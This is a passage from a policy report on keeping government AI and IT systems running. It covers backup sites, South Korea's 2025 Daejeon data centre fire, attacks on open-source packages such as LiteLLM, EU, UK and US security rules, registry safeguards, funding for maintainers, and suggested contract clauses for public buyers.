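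Real diversity is also expensive, because it takes more engineering work and more staff. France's Adastra supercomputer has a section with 112 AMD chips, so a flaw in NVIDIA's driver would not affect that section. But a model tuned for one company's chips needs more work to run well on another's, and engineers must test every update twice. Keeping one specialist on duty at all hours takes at least five people, since a week has 168 hours and people take holidays. The small country in the previous section has ten administrators, so five more would increase its team by half. Even then, both sites might run Linux, Kubernetes and PyTorch, and a flaw in any of these could affect both.

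Two cheaper measures provide some of the same protection. The second site can wait a week before installing routine updates that the first site installs sooner. It should also have its own administrator accounts and publishing credentials, so that one stolen credential does not give an attacker access to both sites. Neither measure helps against a flaw that both sites already have.

### The Daejeon fire

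An accident in South Korea showed the harm that can follow when a government lacks duplicate systems. On 26 September 2025, a fire broke out while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries at the Daejeon data centre of the National Information Resources Service, which runs the government's computer systems. The fire interrupted 709 systems, including postal services, mobile identity cards and bookings for cremations. The last ones came back after 95 days, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*.

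Only 28 of the 647 systems then listed at Daejeon had a backup server elsewhere that could take over, and none of the 96 the fire destroyed had one. These figures, which a member of parliament obtained, appear in The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025). The government had been discussing a dedicated backup centre in Gongju since 2008, but budget shortages and other problems had kept it from opening, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Disaster Recovery System Hindered by Budget Constraints... Gongju Center Opening Still Delayed*.

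The government restored the services but lost 858 terabytes of data from G-Drive, where officials kept their working documents, because the drive had no outside copy (The Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*). At $20 a terabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, a copy would have cost about $17,000 a month. The agency said its type of storage made an outside backup impossible, but that limitation was itself a reason to replace the storage.

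The state owned the building but controlled its operation poorly. An audit a year later found that the battery contractor had passed the job to another company, which passed it to two unlicensed firms. Those firms did not switch off the power to the battery rack, and the data centre had never checked their licences. Five months before the fire, an official had turned away fire inspectors, who might have found the danger, because the server rooms were a security zone (The Korea Times, *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire*, 2026).

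The auditors put the damage from the fire at 351.1 billion won, including costs to society, nearly six times the centre's own estimate. Parliament set aside almost as much, 343.4 billion won, for 2026 alone to improve disaster recovery and start moving out of Daejeon. The full programme runs until 2030 and will cost more, so financially it pays for itself only if it prevents more than one such disaster, or a worse one.

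### Choosing what to duplicate

Korea has since decided to duplicate some systems more fully than others. By August 2026, it had sorted about 15,000 public systems into four grades by their effect on people's lives, instead of mainly by the number of users, as before. The recovery times below come from *국정자원 대전센터 2030년 폐쇄…정부 정보시스템 재해복구체계 전면 강화*, a Korean news report by 김. The AI examples are illustrations and not part of the Korean rules.

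| Grade | Time allowed for recovery | An AI system that might belong here | What it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 hour | A model that sorts emergency calls | A second site, already running |
| A2 | 3 to 12 hours | Translation at border posts | Reserved GPUs with the model installed |
| A3 | 1 to 5 days | The model that helps tax inspectors | Stored weights and an agreement to borrow or rent GPUs |
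| A4 | 3 weeks | Training of the next national model | Copies of the data, code and checkpoints |

Only 76 Korean systems are in the top grade and must run at two data centres, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*. Duplicating only the most urgent systems could also save an AI programme a lot of money. If the small country's 4,000 GPUs are mostly for training and its most urgent model needs 16, the second site can start with 16. A pooled regional facility could supply the GPUs for the lower grades, as long as the members agree in advance who goes first when several need it at once.

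Korea also plans to copy 121 of Daejeon's systems to Gongju in real time by mid-2027. Live copying would have saved the data from the fire, but it also copies a malicious change or an encrypted file within seconds, so Korea would still need older copies that nobody can overwrite.

Korean agencies will have to switch their A1 and A2 systems to the backup site every year and run them from there. For an AI system, the drill should also include disconnecting the foreign provider and switching to the fallback model. The staff who normally use the system should then do a day's work with the fallback model, because a model that answers correctly in a test may still be too slow or too weak for the job.

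## Setting rules and paying for shared software

A country can't repair another organisation's build pipeline, even if it practises its recovery and duplicates its urgent systems. The March attack on LiteLLM depended on how the company had set up its releases, and users had no say in that setup.

The fixes were cheap compared with the damage. In an example with invented figures, separating the scanner from the publishing credentials costs a project $20,000 and prevents an attack with a 5% chance of happening in a year. The attack would cost the project $200,000 and each of 2,000 users $50,000.

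| Who pays for the fix | Expected loss avoided in a year | Worth $20,000? |
|---|---|---|
| The project | 5% × $200,000 = $10,000 | No |
| One user | 5% × $50,000 = $2,500 | No |
| All users together | 5% × 2,000 × $50,000 = $5 million | Yes, 250 times over |

Security problems can go unfixed even when everyone acts sensibly. Beykou's commentary for RUSI says that buyers of AI often lack the leverage or technical knowledge to demand better, while each supplier can reasonably say it is only one link in a long chain. LiteLLM spent money on security after the attack. Dholakia and Jaff report that it paused releases and brought in Google's Mandiant and another security firm, Veria Labs. Their post ends with job advertisements for a security engineer and for someone to keep the pipeline secure.

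Governments can change this calculation by making the project bear more of the loss or by paying for the fix. These are the main rules as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Who has duties | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Makers of software and connected hardware sold in the EU | Since 11 September 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | The same makers, with lighter duties for organisations that support open source | From 11 December 2027 |
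| EU NIS2 directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in important sectors, and much of government | Now, through national laws |
| EU AI Act, cybersecurity of high-risk systems | Makers of high-risk AI systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Data centres, IT service companies and some of their suppliers | Not yet law |
| US memorandum M-26-05 | Federal agencies that buy software | Since 23 January 2026 |

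### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is the broadest of these. A manufacturer must report a severe incident to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. An incident counts as severe if it has put, or could put, malicious code into the product or its users' systems. Nearly every package attack in the previous sections meets that test. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the deadlines as 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice and another month for the final report.

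This reporting duty took effect between the March and October attacks on LiteLLM. LiteLLM sells a commercial edition, so it probably counts as a manufacturer for that edition, but it is less clear how far the duty extends to the free package. It learned of the malicious release shortly before 13:00 UTC on 21 October. An early warning would have been due by 13:00 the next day, more than 23 hours after PyPI had quarantined the package. The warning could have helped authorities reach companies that had installed the package and not yet revoked their keys, though it could not have prevented any installations.

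Manufacturers must also tell affected users, and a national team may do so if the manufacturer is slow. That backup would have been useful in March, because users need warnings that an intruder in the project can't suppress. FutureSearch noted that the owner's account closed the public warning on GitHub as "not planned" while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion, and concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the maintainer's accounts.

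From December 2027, the Act requires manufacturers to assess security risks in production and delivery as well as in design. An honest assessment of LiteLLM's pipeline in March should have found that Trivy, a scanner, could read the publishing credentials. The separate duty to check outside components is less helpful, because it covers components built into a product, and Trivy ran in the pipeline without being part of LiteLLM. Manufacturers must also produce a bill of materials that lists at least the top-level dependencies. A company that built a product on Mastra could have met that minimum without listing easy-day-js, the package that carried the malware.

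Fines under the Cyber Resilience Act can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm BCLP. ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* notes that, as the Act is written, the fines start only in December 2027. A manufacturer that ignores the reporting duty before then may face no fine under the Act.

### Volunteers and stewards

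Open-source developers feared that the Act would make unpaid people liable for software they give away, but the final text mostly exempts them. According to the European Commission, the Act doesn't cover software that its maker doesn't monetise, or people who contribute code to projects they aren't responsible for. Lasse Collin would therefore have had no obligations under the Act for xz. Merely hosting packages doesn't bring a registry under the Act either, according to a summary by the compliance firm Sorena.

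The duty falls instead on companies that build such libraries into products. If they find a flaw in one, they must report it to the maintainer and share any fix they have written. The rule is good because it returns work to the project that everyone uses. It would not have exposed the xz backdoor, because the reports might have gone to Jia Tan, the maintainer who planted it.

A "steward" is a foundation or company that supports an open-source project over a long period without selling it. According to GitHub's *What the EU's new software legislation means for developers* (2024), lawmakers added this category after talking to open-source groups. Stewards need a written security policy and must cooperate with regulators, but they can't be fined. From December 2027, they must also report severe incidents that affect the systems they provide for development. This rule would cover an intrusion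 like the one into Trivy's build system in February 2026, if Aqua counts as a steward and not as a manufacturer.

Mike Milinkovich, who runs the Eclipse Foundation, said that open-source groups were generally pleased with the result, according to TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU’s Cyber Resilience Act*. But Rybczynska (2025) notes in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* that nobody had defined the steward role before and that many questions about its responsibilities remain open. The Commission's guidance of July 2026 is not binding and runs to more than 80 pages, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Exempt volunteers may have to read much of it to learn that they are exempt.

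### NIS2 and the AI Act

NIS2 applies to organisations that use software as well as those that make it. They must manage the risks from their direct suppliers, including how securely those suppliers develop software, and report significant incidents on a similar timetable. A hospital that bought a chatbot would have to ask its vendor about the gateway inside it. If the hospital's own developers installed LiteLLM from PyPI instead, it would have no contract with anyone, and nobody would be obliged to answer its questions. The Commission proposed targeted amendments to NIS2 in January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU Commission’s new guidance to push Cybersecurity Resilience Act* (2026).

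The AI Act is the only one of these laws that deals directly with poisoned models. Makers of high-risk systems must, where appropriate, guard against tampering with training data and pre-trained components. A model that sorts emergency calls is high-risk, while a bank's customer chatbot normally isn't. The duty was due to start in August 2026. An amendment moved it to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI inside products covered by other EU safety laws, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Regulators will then have to decide what counts as adequate protection against model backdoors, which nobody can reliably detect.

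A company that sells a high-risk AI product can use its compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act to satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity rule, as long as it shows that the product has the level of protection the AI Act requires. This saves the company from doing the paperwork twice.

### Britain's data centres

Britain has treated data centres as critical national infrastructure, like power and water, since 2024. This status imposed no security duties, and the UK government's *Data centres*, a policy paper updated in March 2026, says there were still no minimum requirements for cybersecurity or resilience. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require operators to manage risks and report serious incidents, including near misses, to Ofcom, the communications regulator. The Bill returns to the House of Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise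 communications challenges* (2026).

The rules would apply to data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if the owner uses the site only for itself. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a ministry's 4,000 GPUs would draw 6 megawatts, so the rules would cover the ministry only if it rented space to others. Services that handle secret or top secret government data are also exempt. The most sensitive national AI facilities could therefore fall outside the rules and would need equivalent ones.

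The Bill defines a data centre service by its building, power, cooling and security, so a malicious package on a tenant's server is mostly the tenant's responsibility. According to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*, regulators could also designate a company as a "critical supplier" if its failure would seriously disrupt the economy or daily life. A widely used commercial gateway might qualify, but it is hard to see how a regulator would designate a volunteer project abroad.

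Customers might also be warned too late. Business Quarter reports that providers would identify and notify affected customers after sending their full report, which is due within 72 hours. Thieves have used stolen AI keys within minutes. The warning may also look suspicious, since a criminal could send a similar message telling people to change their passwords.

Two newer British plans could affect AI facilities. The Data Centre Covenant of October 2026 offers strategic sites faster grid connections in return for several commitments, including above-baseline cyber standards, according to Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026). For a company waiting years for power, that is probably a stronger incentive than a fine. Ministers also plan to ban critical infrastructure providers from paying ransoms, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct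 ransomware*. An operator covered by the ban could not pay to recover a model if it lost its only copy to ransomware.

### The American retreat from mandatory forms

The United States had gone further in procurement than most countries, then reversed course. Under the earlier rules, companies selling software to federal agencies signed a form stating that they followed certain secure practices. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, White House budget director Vought (2026) revoked those rules as "unproven and burdensome". Agencies must still keep a full inventory of their software and hardware, but each now decides what assurance it needs and whether to ask for the form or a bill of materials.

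Companies that signed the form stated, among other things, that they separated and protected their build environments. The best argument for the form is that LiteLLM could not have signed it truthfully without first fixing the fault that let the March attackers in. But the rules exempted software that agencies obtained free of charge, so an agency could have installed LiteLLM from PyPI without any form. Nobody routinely checked the signed statements either. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) expects the new approach to create more uncertainty for sellers, because each agency can ask for something different.

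Official guidance continues to favour software bills of materials. SecurityWeek notes that the US government and its allies had recently published a joint case for adopting them widely. CISA's August 2025 draft of what they should contain would add a hash for each component and a note of whether the bill was produced from the source code, the build or the finished product. That note would have mattered in the case of Mastra, whose declared and installed dependencies differed. For AI, agencies from the US, Australia, Britain and New Zealand issued *AI Data Security* (2025), which advises organisations to record where data came from, verify its hashes and sign later changes. These recommendations are sound, but organisations are not required to follow them.

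### Paperwork and unread lists

Vought's complaint deserves an answer, because a company can complete every form and still be breached. By October, LiteLLM would have done well on most questionnaires, but the leaked key it had listed for revocation still worked. Companies can satisfy a documentation rule by producing documents alone, so regulators and buyers should ask for a test wherever one exists.

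Bills of materials are needed mainly after an attack, so the critics' other objection, that nobody reads them, is weak even though it is largely true on an ordinary day. But a list stored as a PDF on a lawyer's computer won't help much after an attack, and there seems to be no good public measurement of how much time these lists save.

The Cyber Resilience Act also lets authorities collect manufacturers' component lists, then anonymize and combine them to see which components Europe depends on most. A government could use the result to decide which projects to fund.

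### What registries can do

A registry can change the behaviour of millions of developers without a new law. Since the start of 2024, PyPI has required two-factor login for everyone who publishes. This protects against stolen passwords, but the March attackers used a publishing token, which works without a second factor. GitHub, which owns npm, abolished npm's older permanent tokens in late 2025 and capped new publishing tokens at 90 days. A 90-day cap would not have stopped the March attackers either, since they used LiteLLM's token within five days of stealing it.

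Trusted publishing removes the need for stored tokens, and Telnyx adopted it after its own compromise, according to Akamai. It is still optional on both registries. Making it compulsory would force some projects to move their releases to a build service that the registry supports. LiteLLM, whose pipeline had run on CircleCI, began publishing from GitHub Actions when it switched. A reasonable compromise would be to require trusted publishing only for the few thousand most downloaded packages.

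Some registry rules close a security gap before anyone exploits it. PyPI, for example, stopped accepting new files for old releases. Seth Larson of PyPI wrote at the time, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that nobody was known to have exploited the weakness. Such rules cost little, but no one can measure their effect.

Quarantine has the clearest evidence that it works. People and machines downloaded the malicious LiteLLM versions about 780 times a minute in March and about 470 times a minute in October, until PyPI blocked them. If PyPI had acted in October as soon as security companies detected the release, there would have been around 2,800 malicious downloads instead of 49,000. A registry could quarantine a new release automatically when several trusted companies report it independently. Automatic quarantine would sometimes block a good release, and attackers might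 try to trigger false alarms, so the registry should hold back only the new version. In March, every version of LiteLLM was unavailable from PyPI for several hours.

There is less evidence on whether blocking install scripts works. Since npm began blocking them in July, the major attacks on AI packages covered in this report have been on PyPI, which the block doesn't cover. That is consistent with the block working, but there have been too few attacks to tell, and PyPI was already a popular target.

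### Paying maintainers

Fines don't help a project that has no money, and volunteers can stop working on it. *The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) estimated that writing the most widely used open-source software once would cost about $4 billion, while its users would have to spend $8.8 trillion if each had to write its own. Maintainers receive very little of that value.

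Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, the best-known public programme, had committed more than €20 million to about 60 projects by 2025. In the United States, the foundation that runs PyPI withdrew from a $1.5 million government grant in October 2025 because the terms restricted its diversity work. The grant would have paid for automatic checks of every package uploaded. Anthropic gave the foundation the same amount in January 2026, partly for that purpose. In March, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others gave $12.5 million to open-source security through the Linux Foundation. These sums are small given how heavily the companies depend on the software, and a company can stop giving at any time.

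Some evidence suggests that funding open source projects improves their security, though most of it comes from interested parties. GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund gives projects $10,000 each along with security training, and GitHub reported that the first 71 projects fixed more than 1,100 flaws. Nobody knows how many they would have fixed anyway. Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers on behalf of its customers, found in a 2024 survey that paid maintainers were 55% more likely to follow important security practices, but this may be partly because better-run projects find it easier to get paid.

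Money would probably have helped xz most. A paid second maintainer, whose identity a funder had checked, would have left less room for a stranger to gain trust by offering help. Lack of money was not the main problem at LiteLLM, a company with customers and staff. Governments should therefore fund the volunteers and regulate the companies, and the European rules roughly follow this distinction.

### Clauses for a public buyer

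A government can ask more of its own suppliers before 2027 by adding clauses to their contracts. A contract binds only the company that signs it, so the clauses make the vendor responsible for the free software inside its product. Ministries that use the same wording will have more leverage than a ministry negotiating alone.

| Clause | Case behind it |
|---|---|
| The supplier tells the buyer within 24 hours of learning that malicious code has reached its product, its build pipeline or a component of either. It uses a contact route that both sides have tested. | LiteLLM, March, when an account the attackers had probably taken over closed the public warning |
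| With each release, the supplier provides a bill of materials made from the running system, including models, datasets and build tools. Asked about any component, it says within four hours whether and where it uses it. | Mastra and Trivy |
| No job that runs outside tools or outsiders' code can read a publishing credential or write to a release cache. The buyer may test this every year. | LiteLLM, March, and TanStack |
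| After a suspected theft, the supplier revokes every exposed credential before issuing replacements, and demonstrates that the old ones fail. | Aqua, and LiteLLM's master key |
| The supplier waits three days before using a new version of a component, except for a security fix that a named engineer has approved. | Axios |
| The supplier gives 30 days' notice before changing the model, its chat template or its settings, except in an emergency, and keeps the old version available meanwhile. | Providers that change the model behind a name |
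| The supplier keeps build and access logs for 12 months where its own administrators cannot alter them. | LiteLLM, October, 147 days after the key leaked |
| The buyer holds the configuration, the administrator access and, where the licence allows, the weights it needs to run the service alone. Both sides practise this once a year. | The June export directive |
| If the supplier breaks these terms and a breach follows, it pays the buyer's costs of replacing credentials and rebuilding systems, up to the value of the contract. | The losses that LiteLLM's users bore |
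| The supplier spends 1% of the price on maintaining the open-source components with the greatest reach in its product, and names the recipients. | xz |

Small suppliers may struggle with the full list, so for a low-risk system a buyer could keep only the clauses on notice, components and credentials. On a contract worth $5 million a year, the 1% clause would raise $50,000 a year, enough to pay a part-time maintainer for a library like xz.
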